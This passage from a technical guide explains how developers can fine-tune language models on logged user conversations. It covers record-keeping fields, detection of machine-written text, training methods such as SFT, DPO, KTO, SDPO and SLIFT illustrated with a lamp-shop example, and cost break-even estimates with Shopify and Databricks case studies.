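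| Author of each part | Model: greeting and closing line; employee: returns rule | Training only on what a person wrote |
| Model and version | The exact name of the assistant's model | Removing one model's outputs |
| Prompt version | Instructions with the March returns policy | Finding answers based on an old policy |
| Permission | The notice the customer saw, her choice, the model provider's terms | Leaving out data the shop may not use |
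| User | Random customer number | Removing one user's data; keeping it on one side of the test split |
| Edits | Both versions, who changed what and why | Building preference pairs; undoing bad corrections |
| Date | Day of the answer and of each edit | Splitting by time; finding text from before a change |
| Use | Training sets and models that contain the example | Knowing which models to retrain |

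The model field is easy to neglect when an app's assistant seems to stay the same, even though providers replace the models behind it. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes WildChat's logs as covering six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, in just over two years. If one of those models turned out to give faulty answers, a developer without this field couldn't pick those answers out.

The record for a repaired answer needs to name every model that contributed to it. In Shopify's procedure, some models write criticisms, another writes the instruction and the assistant writes the new answer. If a provider's terms forbid training on its model's output, the developer may need to find every example that the model influenced, including those for which it only wrote criticisms.

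Whatever the law requires, deleting a customer's data also means using the parent field to find and delete every copy and rewritten version. If 20 customers asked the same question and the shop removed the duplicates, it should note that the other 19 records exist so that it can use one of them if the customer whose record it kept asks for deletion. Deleting an example from the file doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, so the last field in the table shows which models still need attention.

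### Machine text under a human name

The author field is wrong if the person it names pasted the text from a chatbot. This is now common in messages to organisations. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that models helped write roughly 18% of the text in consumers' financial complaints by late 2024. Kommersant (November 2026), relaying a Guardian report, quoted a senior caseworker in Britain's Labour Party as saying that people use AI in some way for half of the emails the party receives.

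Pasted text in a customer's question does little harm if the question is used only as context. It matters more in a correction, because the model learns to copy corrections. If the lamp shop's employee asks another chatbot to write the corrections, the shop trains on that chatbot's output but labels it "human" in its records.

Software can detect much machine-written text, but its accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three commercial detectors on human writing, model text from a simple prompt, and model text that imitated a particular author. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared the commercial detector Pangram with general models that were given the text and asked who wrote it. Two other studies used harder material. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026) had models rewrite human texts,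 and *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) tested free detectors on short passages, measuring length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. In English, 200 tokens are about 150 words.

| Text | Detector | Machine text caught | Human text wrongly flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents of about 750 words on average | Pangram 4.1; Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | About 0.01% | Desai and colleagues |
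| 500 words, simple prompt | Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai | 99–100% | 0–4% | Epoch AI |
| 500 words, imitating an author | The same three | 82–90% | 0–4% | Epoch AI |
| Human text rewritten by a model | The two best free detectors | 15–31% | 1% | Perrone and Romano |
| 200 tokens | Binoculars, a free detector | 59% | About 5% | Janga and Zhan |
| 50 tokens | Binoculars | 22% | About 5% | Janga and Zhan |

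Customer messages are usually short, and employees often use a chatbot to polish their own drafts, so a shop's log resembles the texts that are hard to classify more than the easy ones. Strong general models handle polished text better than the free detectors. Claude Fable 5.2 detected machine wording in 81% of the human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, although some edits changed only about 2% of the words.

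Simple detectors make more errors on short texts because they average a score over all tokens, and an average over fewer tokens varies more. If the typical score of human text stays the same at every length, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens will flag 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50. Janga and Zhan found that Binoculars, set for long text, flagged 29% of ten-token human passages. Trained detectors can do better. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that its detector for scientific writing caught over 88% of machine-written prose passages under 100 words. But trained detectors can also fail badly outside the conditions they were set for. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) describes a Kazakh detector that, at its default setting, flagged 8% of human essays but 82% of human-written 50-word excerpts.

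Suppose the lamp shop has 10,000 messages of 50 tokens each, 9,000 written by people and 1,000 by machines. Binoculars would flag about 220 of the machine-written messages and 450 of the human ones. Deleting the flagged messages would remove about twice as many human messages as machine ones and leave 780 machine messages in the data. For longer texts, the best detectors wrongly flag so little human writing that deletion is reasonable. Detection need not be expensive either. Desai and colleagues put the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per 1,000 documents, against $376 for Pangram at its standard price.

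A detector's scores can also determine how often each text enters the training data. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) tested this on two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. With enough human text in the data, this weighting prevented the decline that repeated training on model output caused. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scored groups of texts rather than single ones and deleted the most suspicious groups first. In its very small experiment, the trained model lost facts when the share of data deleted exceeded the share that was machine-written.

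General-purpose models can sometimes identify which model wrote an answer when the log doesn't record it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the stories and articles written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other companies, the models that Desai and colleagues tested were right at most 35% of the time, and they usually mistook the open-weight model Kimi K3 for Claude. A team that doesn't know which open-weight model wrote its old answers therefore probably can't find out this way.

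The shop can avoid most of this guesswork for its own staff. The software employees use to correct replies can record whether they typed or pasted each passage, and prompt them for the source when they paste.

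## Which training methods can learn from logged conversations?

A training method can use up to three parts of a logged interaction: the request x (including the standing instructions and earlier messages), the answer y, and the user's next message or action u. Some methods reduce u to a yes or no, while others use its words.

All of them work by changing probabilities. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives the whole answer y to the request x. A model writes one token at a time, so this probability is a product over the tokens, and its logarithm is a sum:

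log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here y₁ is the first token of the answer, y₂ the second, and so on. Each method defines a loss, a number that training is meant to make as small as possible.

### Copying accepted answers

SFT uses u only as a filter. The developer keeps the interactions in which the user seemed satisfied or a judge approved the answer, and then minimises the average of

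SFT loss = −log π(y | x).

The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the logged answer. It has no term for a bad answer, so an interaction that fails the filter contributes nothing to training.

Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on all the answers in WildFeedback, the collection of ChatGPT conversations picked for their feedback, without filtering them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, its win rate fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, its score fell from 58.1% to 51.2%. Users had complained in more than half of these conversations, and some of the answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which does worse than Qwen3-4B on many tests of this kind. Filtering by user satisfaction would address only the first problem, because a user in 2023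 could be happy with an answer that a newer model would have improved on.

### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the usual way to train on preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined its loss for a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ to the same request:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

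The reference model π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so each fraction measures how much more or less probable an answer has become. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The parameter β, often 0.1, sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its old behaviour.

In the lamp shop's pair, the 30-day answer is y⁺ and the 14-day answer is y⁻. At the start both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then multiplies the probability of the 30-day answer by e⁵ and divides that of the 14-day answer by e¹⁵, with β at 0.1, the difference inside σ is 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. The pair's weight in the next update also falls, from 0.5 to 0.12, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting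 could make the model degenerate.

The loss depends only on how much the probability of the right answer has changed relative to that of the wrong one. Dividing the right answer's probability by e⁵ and the wrong answer's by e²⁵ would give the same loss of 0.13, although the right answer has become less likely. A developer should therefore track the probability of the better answers during training as well as the loss.

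Logs rarely contain two answers to one request, except where a user asked the model to try again or somebody corrected an answer. Rafailov and colleagues also assume that the reference model wrote the answers in the pairs. If it didn't, they first train a reference model on the better answers with SFT. A shop would need this step if its logged answers came from another company's model.

### One mark per answer

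KTO needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who described how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each answer needs only a good or a bad mark, such as a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down:

loss for a good answer = λ₊ [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

loss for a bad answer = λ₋ [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

The quantity r = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] measures how much more probable the answer has become, as in DPO. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers the model now gives, and it measures how far the model has drifted overall. A good answer lowers the loss only if its r rises more than z, so a change that raises both equally does not lower it. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ set how much good and bad answers count.

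These weights matter for logs because complaints outnumber praise. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that λ₊n₊ / (λ₋n₋) lies between 1 and 1.5, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted roughly 15 negative examples per positive one from chat logs. At that ratio, with λ₋ set to 1, the recommended λ₊ is between 15 and 22.5.

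In the KTO experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model still did better than its DPO counterpart after the team discarded 90% of the good examples, leaving ten bad ones for each good one. In another test, the team kept only one answer per request, which cut the data by 72%. The KTO model won 63% of comparisons against the reference answers and the DPO model won 60%, with margins of error of nearly four points each. This is good evidence that developers can train a model without paired answers, but weak evidence that KTO is better than DPO. However, the good and bad labels came from curated preference data, which is cleaner than users' clicks.

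KTO has some protection against wrong marks. Because σ flattens at both ends, an answer whose r is far from z has almost no influence on training. If the rest of the data has made an answer very unlikely, one mistaken thumbs-up won't make it likely. But Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this flattening can also keep the model from learning from examples that are correct but hard.

### A reward read from behaviour

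Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximise the average of

R(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

over answers that the model itself writes. R(x, y) is the reward, and the second term is a penalty for drifting from the reference model. DPO has the same aim. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(R(x, y)/β). The probabilities of such a model therefore reveal the reward, up to a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels when DPO compares two answers to one request, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

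With a reward read from behaviour, the difficulty is that users have reacted only to the logged answers. The developer can train a reward model to predict how they would react to new ones. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji that users of its chatbot can attach to an answer. For each logged answer, the reward model gives a probability p of a heart, and its loss is

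−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)],

where s is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if not. Only about 0.1% of answers had one. The team built a training set of a million examples and raised the share of hearts in it to 10%, since a model can predict "no heart" every time and be right 99.9% of the time on the raw log.

The chatbot then wrote four answers to each request, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety scored answers to other requests. In a live test with at least a million requests per version, a small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7% (95% interval about 1% to 19%), and a larger weight raised it by 28%. That is an increase from 1,000 hearts per million answers to roughly 1,100 and 1,280. The helpfulness score dropped by 4% with the small weight and by 16% with the larger one. A small company could hardly repeat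 this, because 10,000 answers would bring in only ten hearts if its users left them as rarely.

*CharacterFlywheel*, whose developers used predicted reactions to select training data, calls their effective use in RL an open research question.

### Why old logs are harder to use

RL assumes that the answers it scores come from the current model. Reusing logged answers requires a correction for how the model has changed since:

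loss = −(average over the log of w · A · log π(y | x)), with w = π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

Here A is the answer's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for that request. Training makes an answer more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. The weight w is larger when the current model is more likely to give the answer than π_old, the version that wrote it. Training treats w as a fixed number.

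In theory this removes the bias. In practice w is a product over all the tokens, and small changes multiply. If the current model makes every token of a 200-token answer 1% more likely, w is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3. If it makes every token 1% less likely, w is about 0.13. A few answers can then dominate the training, and the effective sample size measures how badly:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

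If 99 of 100 logged answers have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, the formula gives 3.9, so the 100 answers are worth about as much as four fresh ones.

In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with answers up to ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed, the model drifted abruptly, and its accuracy dropped sharply, even though they had capped the weights at 8. Taking smaller steps when the effective sample size was low, together with a better baseline, kept training stable with answers up to 128 updates old. Milder staleness is also harmful. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for all three RL algorithms tested as the number of updates on each batch of answers rose from 4 to 16.

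These experiments used answers from a slightly earlier version of the same model, and the researchers knew the old probabilities. A shop's log may be a year old and come from another company's model. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that WildChat, for example, doesn't contain the probabilities ChatGPT gave to its tokens, so nobody can calculate w for it. A developer who runs an open-weight model can save each token's probability with the answer, which takes few resources and avoids having to reconstruct the old model later.

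Old feedback can be irrelevant even with correct weights. If the shop's current model already gives the 30-day rule, it can learn little from complaints about the 14-day answer, and the log doesn't contain its new mistakes. DPO also has this problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the use of pairs written by an older or different model as DPO's primary limitation, because the model being trained soon writes text that looks nothing like them.

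The requests in an old log stay useful longer than the answers, however, so a developer can have the current model answer them again. In the experiments of *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the current model writes two answers to each request and a ranking model picks the better one for the next round of DPO. No user has seen these answers, so the quality of the training data depends on the ranking model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that training on fresh answers is less likely than SFT to make a model forget other abilities. Cursor has enough users to train on reactions that are only hours old, which avoids most of the problem of outdated answers.

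### One corrected email, used three ways

An edit gives the developer more than a rating does, because it contains a better answer to the same request. For example, the lamp shop's assistant might draft the reply y, "Dear Ms Hall, you can return unopened lamps within 14 days. Kind regards". The employee then changes the middle to "you can return lamps within 30 days, opened or not", which gives the edited version y′. Misra and colleagues derive a training signal from each of the three uses of an edit.

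For SFT, the edited version is the target text, and the loss is −log π(y′ | x).

For DPO, y′ is the better answer in a preference pair and y is the worse one. The greeting and closing line are the same in both versions, so most of the difference comes from the returns rule.

Finally, the edit has a cost. Misra and colleagues count the smallest number of words that somebody must insert, delete or replace to turn y into y′, and divide it by the length of the draft. The employee deleted "unopened", replaced "14" with "30" and inserted "opened or not", which makes five changes to 13 words, so the cost c is 5/13, or 0.38. The developer can train a cost model f(x, y) to predict c for any draft and then use RL to minimise the average of

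f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

This cost measures how much the employee typed, not how much harm the error could do. If the employee had changed only "14" to "30", the cost would have been 0.08, less than for a new greeting.

Misra and colleagues predict from a mathematical analysis that the methods have different weaknesses. SFT does well if users edit all the way to a good answer, but it copies half-finished edits. DPO can learn from unfinished edits if they improve the answer and the logged pairs cover the kinds of answers the model might give. Learning from the cost works best if a simple rule can predict that cost.

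In a test of this, a language model played the user, with hidden style preferences that depended on the kind of text. This produced 10,000 edited emails and 20,000 edited summaries. The simulated user was either thorough, correcting everything, or partial, correcting only some things. The table gives the average number of changes per word of the draft when the trained models wrote for a thorough user, so lower is better.

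| Training | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| SFT on the edited text | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| DPO on draft and edit | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| SFT and DPO losses added | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Several models, chosen by live cost | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

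SFT on partially edited summaries achieved almost nothing, as the analysis predicts. DPO was the best single choice for emails but made summaries worse than no training when the edits were thorough. Training on the sum of the SFT and DPO losses worked far better for summaries. The method in the last row keeps all three trained models and sends each new request to the one with the lowest average cost so far, with a bonus for models it has rarely tried. It was never the best method, but it always came close.

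Misra and colleagues didn't run the version that trains on the cost because it was hard to implement, so the comparison covers only two of the three uses and their combinations. The simulated user also had stable preferences and never made a careless edit. DPO and the combined loss both produced models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and the team cut off the repetitions before measuring. For a business with a few thousand corrected emails, the safest lesson is to save both versions of each email and test more than one method.

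### The user's reply as a teacher

Most users don't edit answers, but many write back. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the reply without turning it into a mark or a rewritten answer. In their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), the teacher is the model with the user's next message and an instruction to let it guide the answer, and the student is the same model without them. Training reduces the gap between their predictions at each token of the logged answer:

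SDPO loss = sum over the tokens of KL( π(· | x, h) ‖ π̄(· | x, u, h) )

Here h is the part of the logged answer before the token, and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. The bar in π̄ means that training treats the teacher as fixed during each step. KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over tokens sampled from p. It is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they differ more.

Suppose the student gives "14" a probability of 0.9 where the number appears, and the teacher, whose context includes the customer's objection, gives it 0.05. The signal for that token is log(0.05/0.9), or −2.9, which strongly lowers its probability. The two assign nearly the same probabilities to "Dear Ms Hall", so training barely changes the greeting. SFT, by contrast, would raise the probability of every token. If the customer's next message is about something else, the signal should be close to zero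 throughout, as Kleine Buening and colleagues found when they followed a request for an email with a multiplication question.

The method can use old logs without knowing the old model's probabilities, but stale logs are still a problem because it corrects the model only along answers that another model wrote. Li and colleagues, who built on the method, proved that the resulting error in the direction of training is at most proportional to the difference between the partial answers in the log and those the current model would write.

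The 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback gave about 50,000 combinations of request, answer and reply. After training on them, Qwen3-8B improved by 2.6 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by 1.1 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. It also gained 1.5 points on the difficult requests of Arena-Hard, 2.5 on that test's creative writing and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 on Arena-Hard's difficult requests. Two versions of Olmo3, another open-weight model, improved only slightly. When Qwen3-8B was trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead, its gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 and IFEval were about half as large, and it lost 0.6 points on Arena-Hard's difficult requests.

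A second experiment trained a model for one simulated user who liked short, casual answers. The model beat its starting version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in over 95% after 200. When the user's preference reversed, the model adapted. Such adaptation is useful for a personal assistant but risky for a model that serves everyone.

### Limiting each change to where it applies

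Li and colleagues addressed this risk in August 2026 with a method called SLIFT. The model first splits each reply into single points and sorts them by their relation to the original request. A point is a "fix" if every fully correct answer must satisfy it, a "spec" if it suits some correct answers but isn't necessary, and "null" if it gives no reliable direction. Suppose the lamp shop's customer replies that the policy in her order confirmation allows 30 days, that she'd prefer a list, and that she also needs a bulb. The 30 days are a fix, the list is a spec, and the bulb is null. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B labeled 19% of the points fixes, 43% specs and 38% null.

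SLIFT then trains two LoRA adapters on the same frozen model. The first, called the Generalist, learns only from fixes, through a modified form of self-distillation:

loss = average over the tokens of [ KL( π_G(· | x, h) ‖ π₀(· | x, F, h) ) + ½ KL( π_G(· | x, h) ‖ π₀(· | x, h) ) ]

Here π_G is the model with the Generalist adapter, π₀ is the original model and F is the list of fixes. The first term moves the Generalist towards what the original model would write if it had the fixes. The second term keeps the Generalist close to the original model's normal behaviour, which limits side effects.

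The second adapter, the Specialist, learns from specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then either keeps the answer or writes a short instruction for improving it, which the Generalist carries out once. The Specialist never sees the customer's reply during training, so it has to learn to predict when a list would help from the request and the answer alone. This is meant to keep a preference for lists from spreading to every email.

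Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 15,000 interactions from WildFB, another set of feedback drawn from WildChat. They also re-tested the older methods. For SFT and DPO, the model itself used the feedback to rewrite the logged answers.

| Experiment | Training of Qwen3-8B | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | None | 83.9 | 49.3 | 62.5 |
| | SDPO, WildFeedback | 85.0 | 51.9 | 63.3 |
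| | SDPO, random WildChat | 84.5 | 50.7 | 62.4 |
| Li and colleagues | None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| | SFT | 81.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 |
| | DPO | 82.0 | 43.8 | 61.9 |
| | SDPO | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| | SLIFT, Generalist only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 |
| | SLIFT, both adapters | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |

SLIFT improved instruction-following and open-ended answers but barely changed knowledge. Ministral3-14B, a model from another family, showed the same pattern. Training one adapter on both fixes and specs gave Qwen3-8B only 82.9 on IFEval. Omitting the examples in which the Specialist should leave the answer unchanged reduced the score to 72.2, well below the untrained model, probably because the Specialist then kept rewriting answers that already followed the instructions.

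SDPO improved Qwen3-8B in the first experiment but left it worse than it was without training in the second. Li and colleagues used different conversations, fewer interactions and a LoRA adapter for SDPO, and the results don't show which of these differences mattered. Since both teams tested their own method against alternatives, a developer shouldn't count on a gain from either method without testing it on the app's own traffic.

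Learning from feedback looks easier when the feedback is simulated. On MemoryBench, where a language model plays the user, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. Li and colleagues had another model check the feedback, and it rated 97% of simulated first replies as fully usable, compared with 50% of real ones. That difference also affects how well the results of the edit experiments apply to real employees.

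### What each method needs, and what wrong feedback does to it

None of these methods checks whether the user is right. SLIFT's sorting step comes closest, but it requires the model to judge whether a correct answer must satisfy the point, which it can't determine without the shop's policy. Correct examples outweigh errors that are random and rare, but if many customers make the same mistake, more data only reinforces it. *Learning through Discernment*, which tested a model that retrains every night, recommends leaving out unclear reactions rather than guessing what they mean.

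Suppose that the assistant correctly gives the 30-day limit, and a customer insists that it is 60:

| Method | What it needs | What the false objection can do |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on accepted answers | Requests with answers that passed a filter | The filter drops a correct answer. The opposite error is worse: if a customer thanks the assistant for a wrong answer, the model learns to copy it |
| DPO | Two ranked answers to the same request | If the shop has a model rewrite the answer to suit the customer, training makes "60 days" more likely and "30 days" less likely |
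| KTO | One good or bad mark per answer | The correct answer gets a bad mark and becomes less likely, unless other examples strongly support it |
| RL with a reward model | Very many reactions, and new answers from the current model | One objection hardly matters, but if many customers reward "60 days", the model learns to promise it |
| Learning from edits | The draft and the edited version | If an employee gives in and edits the reply, "60 days" becomes the text to copy and the better half of a pair, and the correct draft gets a cost |
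| SDPO | The request, the answer and the user's next message | The teacher takes the objection as guidance and lowers the probability of "30" |
| SLIFT | The same, and a model that can sort feedback reliably | If the model sorts "60 days" as a fix, the error becomes default behaviour. If it sorts it as null, nothing happens |

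## When does fine-tuning on logs pay off for a small developer?

Training on logs takes staff time, computing power and somewhere to run the new model, so a small developer should first check whether a better prompt, a few retrieved examples or a newer model would solve the same problem for less.

### Cheaper alternatives

OpenAI's *Model optimization* sets out the usual order of work: write tests, improve the prompt, and fine-tune only if the task still needs it. The lamp shop's assistant gave the wrong returns period because it didn't have the current policy. Adding the policy to its instructions fixes the error the same day, and the shop can edit that line when the policy changes.

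Logs can also improve an assistant without any training. When a customer writes about a cracked lampshade, the app can search an employee's past corrections for the three most similar cases and insert them into the prompt as examples. The app can start using a new correction within minutes, and it stops using one that is deleted from the database.

Shopify followed the same order with the agent that answers merchants' questions about their stores. An automated process first proposed changes to the agent's prompts, tool definitions and code, and kept the ones that raised a judge's score. Shopify began training a model only when these changes stopped helping.

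Fine-tuning helps when a developer has more good examples than fit into a request, or wants a small, fast model to do a large model's job. In *The Power of Fine-Tuning on Your Data*, Banchik, Chi and colleagues describe such a case at Databricks, a data software company. Its Quick Fix tool suggests repairs when a programmer's code fails. The team logged the failing code, its error message, and the next version that ran successfully. They dropped pairs where the code hadn't changed, because the fault must have been elsewhere, and pairs where it had changed so much that the programmer had probably rewritten it.

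In a live test, Databricks employees accepted fixes from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model 1.4 times as often as fixes from GPT-4o, and received them in half the time. In an offline test, putting five examples in the prompt also helped the small model a lot, but less than fine-tuning did. Databricks sells fine-tuning, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result is stronger evidence that usage logs are useful for training than that a small model would beat today's large ones.

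### A break-even calculation

Let F be the one-off cost of preparing the data, the tests and the first model, U the monthly cost of keeping the model up to date, H the fixed monthly cost of hosting it, and s the saving per request. To recover everything within a year, an app needs this many requests per month:

N = (F/12 + U + H) / s

The values below are assumptions for the lamp shop, with prices from July to September 2026:

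- A request has 2,000 input tokens and the answer has 300.
- F is $3,110, for 60 hours of work at $50 per hour and five training runs at $22.
- U is $522, for ten hours of checking and one new training run.
- The fine-tuned model answers as well as the model it replaces.

The $22 figure comes from *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026). It is the price of training an 8-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens at Tinker, a hosted training service. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out GPUs, the chips that run these models. Beam estimates that the same job costs under $5 on a rented GPU. At either price, computing is a tiny part of F.

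Hosting matters much more. Fireworks AI's *Cost structure* explains that a fine-tuned LoRA model needs a dedicated deployment, which the customer pays for by GPU time. At Together AI, a competitor, one H100 GPU costs $5.49 per hour, or about $3,950 per month, according to Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026). The customer pays this even when nobody is using the assistant.

Some hosts charge per token instead of a fixed fee, including Weights & Biases' *Serverless Inference*, which lets customers bring their own LoRA weights. If the shop paid the listed price of a small open-weight model there, $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, each request would cost $0.00045.

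The table uses the prices that OpenAI listed in late September for its cheap, middle and top models.

| Model to replace | Its cost per request | Monthly requests needed, pay-per-token hosting | Monthly requests needed, dedicated GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.00035 | Never pays off | 13.5 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.007 | 119,000 | 676,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.035 | 23,000 | 135,000 |

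A lamp shop with 10,000 requests per month is far below all of these. Its bill for Sol would be $70 per month, so even a free replacement couldn't recover the cost of preparing the data within a year. The fine-tuned model also costs more per request than Luna, so it saves nothing if Luna is good enough.

Falling prices weaken the financial case for fine-tuning. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that on July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% and the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. By late September, the newer GPT-6 Luna cost half as much again per input token. If the price of Sol halved, the break-even point with pay-per-token hosting would rise from 119,000 to 256,000 requests per month.

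A small developer gains more from better answers than from cheaper tokens. Suppose the employee needs three minutes to correct a bad reply, which costs $2.50. The next table compares three ways to improve an assistant that runs on Sol. The estimates include 20 hours to build the search for past corrections and ten hours to test a new model, with one-off costs spread over a year.

| Change | Extra cost per month | Corrections it must prevent per month |
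|---|---|---|
| Three retrieved examples of 300 tokens in each prompt | $101 | 41 |
| Switching from Sol to Astra | $322 | 129 |
| Fine-tuning, with pay-per-token hosting | $716 | 287 |

Fine-tuning would have to save the employee from correcting nearly 3% of all replies. That is possible if the assistant often makes the same kind of mistake, but retrieved examples might fix those mistakes for a seventh of the cost. These figures depend heavily on the hours assumed, so a developer should recalculate them with their own hours.

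### Shopify's workflow model

Shopify fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to replace the closed model that its assistant, Sidekick, used for building workflows. Merchants describe a routine job in plain English, and Sidekick automates it with a workflow made of triggers, conditions and actions. Shopify reports that the fine-tuned model is 2.2 times faster and 68% cheaper than the closed one.

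Shopify had no conversations to train on at first because the feature hadn't launched. It took workflows that merchants had built by hand, had a stronger model invent a request that could have led to each one, and constructed the steps an ideal assistant would have taken. The trained model eventually did as well as the closed model on 300 hand-written test requests.

Shopify then gave the new model 1% of real traffic. Merchants switched on its workflows at a rate 35% lower than the old agent's. The test had covered the requests Shopify expected, but merchants also wanted to edit existing workflows, set up emails and connect other companies' apps, and some only had a question.

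To find the gaps, Shopify built a judge, adjusted it to match human labels on hundreds of conversations, and sorted the failures by type. Workflows involving email made up 25% of failures, so the team added examples of those. Every week, the system scores new conversations, adds the good ones in which the merchant switched on the workflow, and retrains the model. This closed the gap in two weeks. Shopify found that the rate at which merchants switched on workflows was noisy, so it trained towards the judge's score and used that rate only to check that nothing had got worse.

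A small team can copy some of Shopify's simplest improvements. Shopify stores its workflows in an unusual data format. Having the model write Python, which a program then converts to that format, raised the share of workflows without technical errors by 22 percentage points and the share that did the right thing by 13. Accuracy also improved when the tools had exactly the same names and order in training as in the live product.

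The weekly retraining is harder to copy because somebody has to build the judge, label conversations and update the training data as the product changes. The lamp shop also has too little traffic. One percent of its requests would be 100 per month, which would reveal a gap only if it were very large. The hardware is a smaller obstacle. A run takes 12 hours on two servers with H200 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours if each server has the usual eight. That would cost about $1,150 at the $5.99 per GPU-hour that Morph lists for Together AI.

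### Shopify's store-query agent

Another Shopify agent answers merchants' questions by writing and running database queries, for example to find products that are almost out of stock. Every day, Shopify's models and annotators repair the agent's failed conversations. Shopify then uses SFT to train a smaller model on the repaired conversations, including the reasoning behind each answer. After that, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the judge's scores as the reward.

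Shopify estimates that serving this traffic could cost $27 million per year with a frontier model, one of the most capable and expensive models, and about $1 million, or 96% less, with the fine-tuned model. The first figure is based on average token costs. Both cover only serving, so they leave out the cost of the engineers, the annotators and the models used to criticise each failure. The 96% saving is also relative to a frontier model, and the break-even table shows that the break-even point depends heavily on which model a developer would otherwise use.

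Shopify's agent handles up to 2,000 requests per minute. If it did so all year, it would answer about 1.05 billion requests, and the estimated saving would be 2.5 cents per request. With the same saving per request, the lamp shop would save about $3,000 per year, slightly less than the assumed cost of its first model. Shopify's average traffic must be below its peak, so its true saving per request is higher, but even if it were three times as high, the shop couldn't pay for annotators or daily retraining with what it saved.

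Shopify achieved part of the gain in speed without changing the model's weights. It trained about 1,500 special tokens to have the same effect as the agent's roughly 6,000-token instructions. In a load test, this cut the time to a complete answer by about 38%. The method requires control of the serving software, so a developer who rents a closed model can't use it, but can shorten the instructions by hand.

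### Evidence from smaller teams

Small teams have published little about training on their own users' conversations. The closest example in scale is *Distillation with Programmatic Data Curation*, by Jesson, Bianconi and colleagues at TensorZero, a start-up that makes software for language-model apps. They used benchmark tasks instead of user conversations, and fine-tuned small models on the successful attempts of a larger one, GPT-4.1. Training one of these small models, GPT-4.1 mini, cost between $2.30 and $32 per task.

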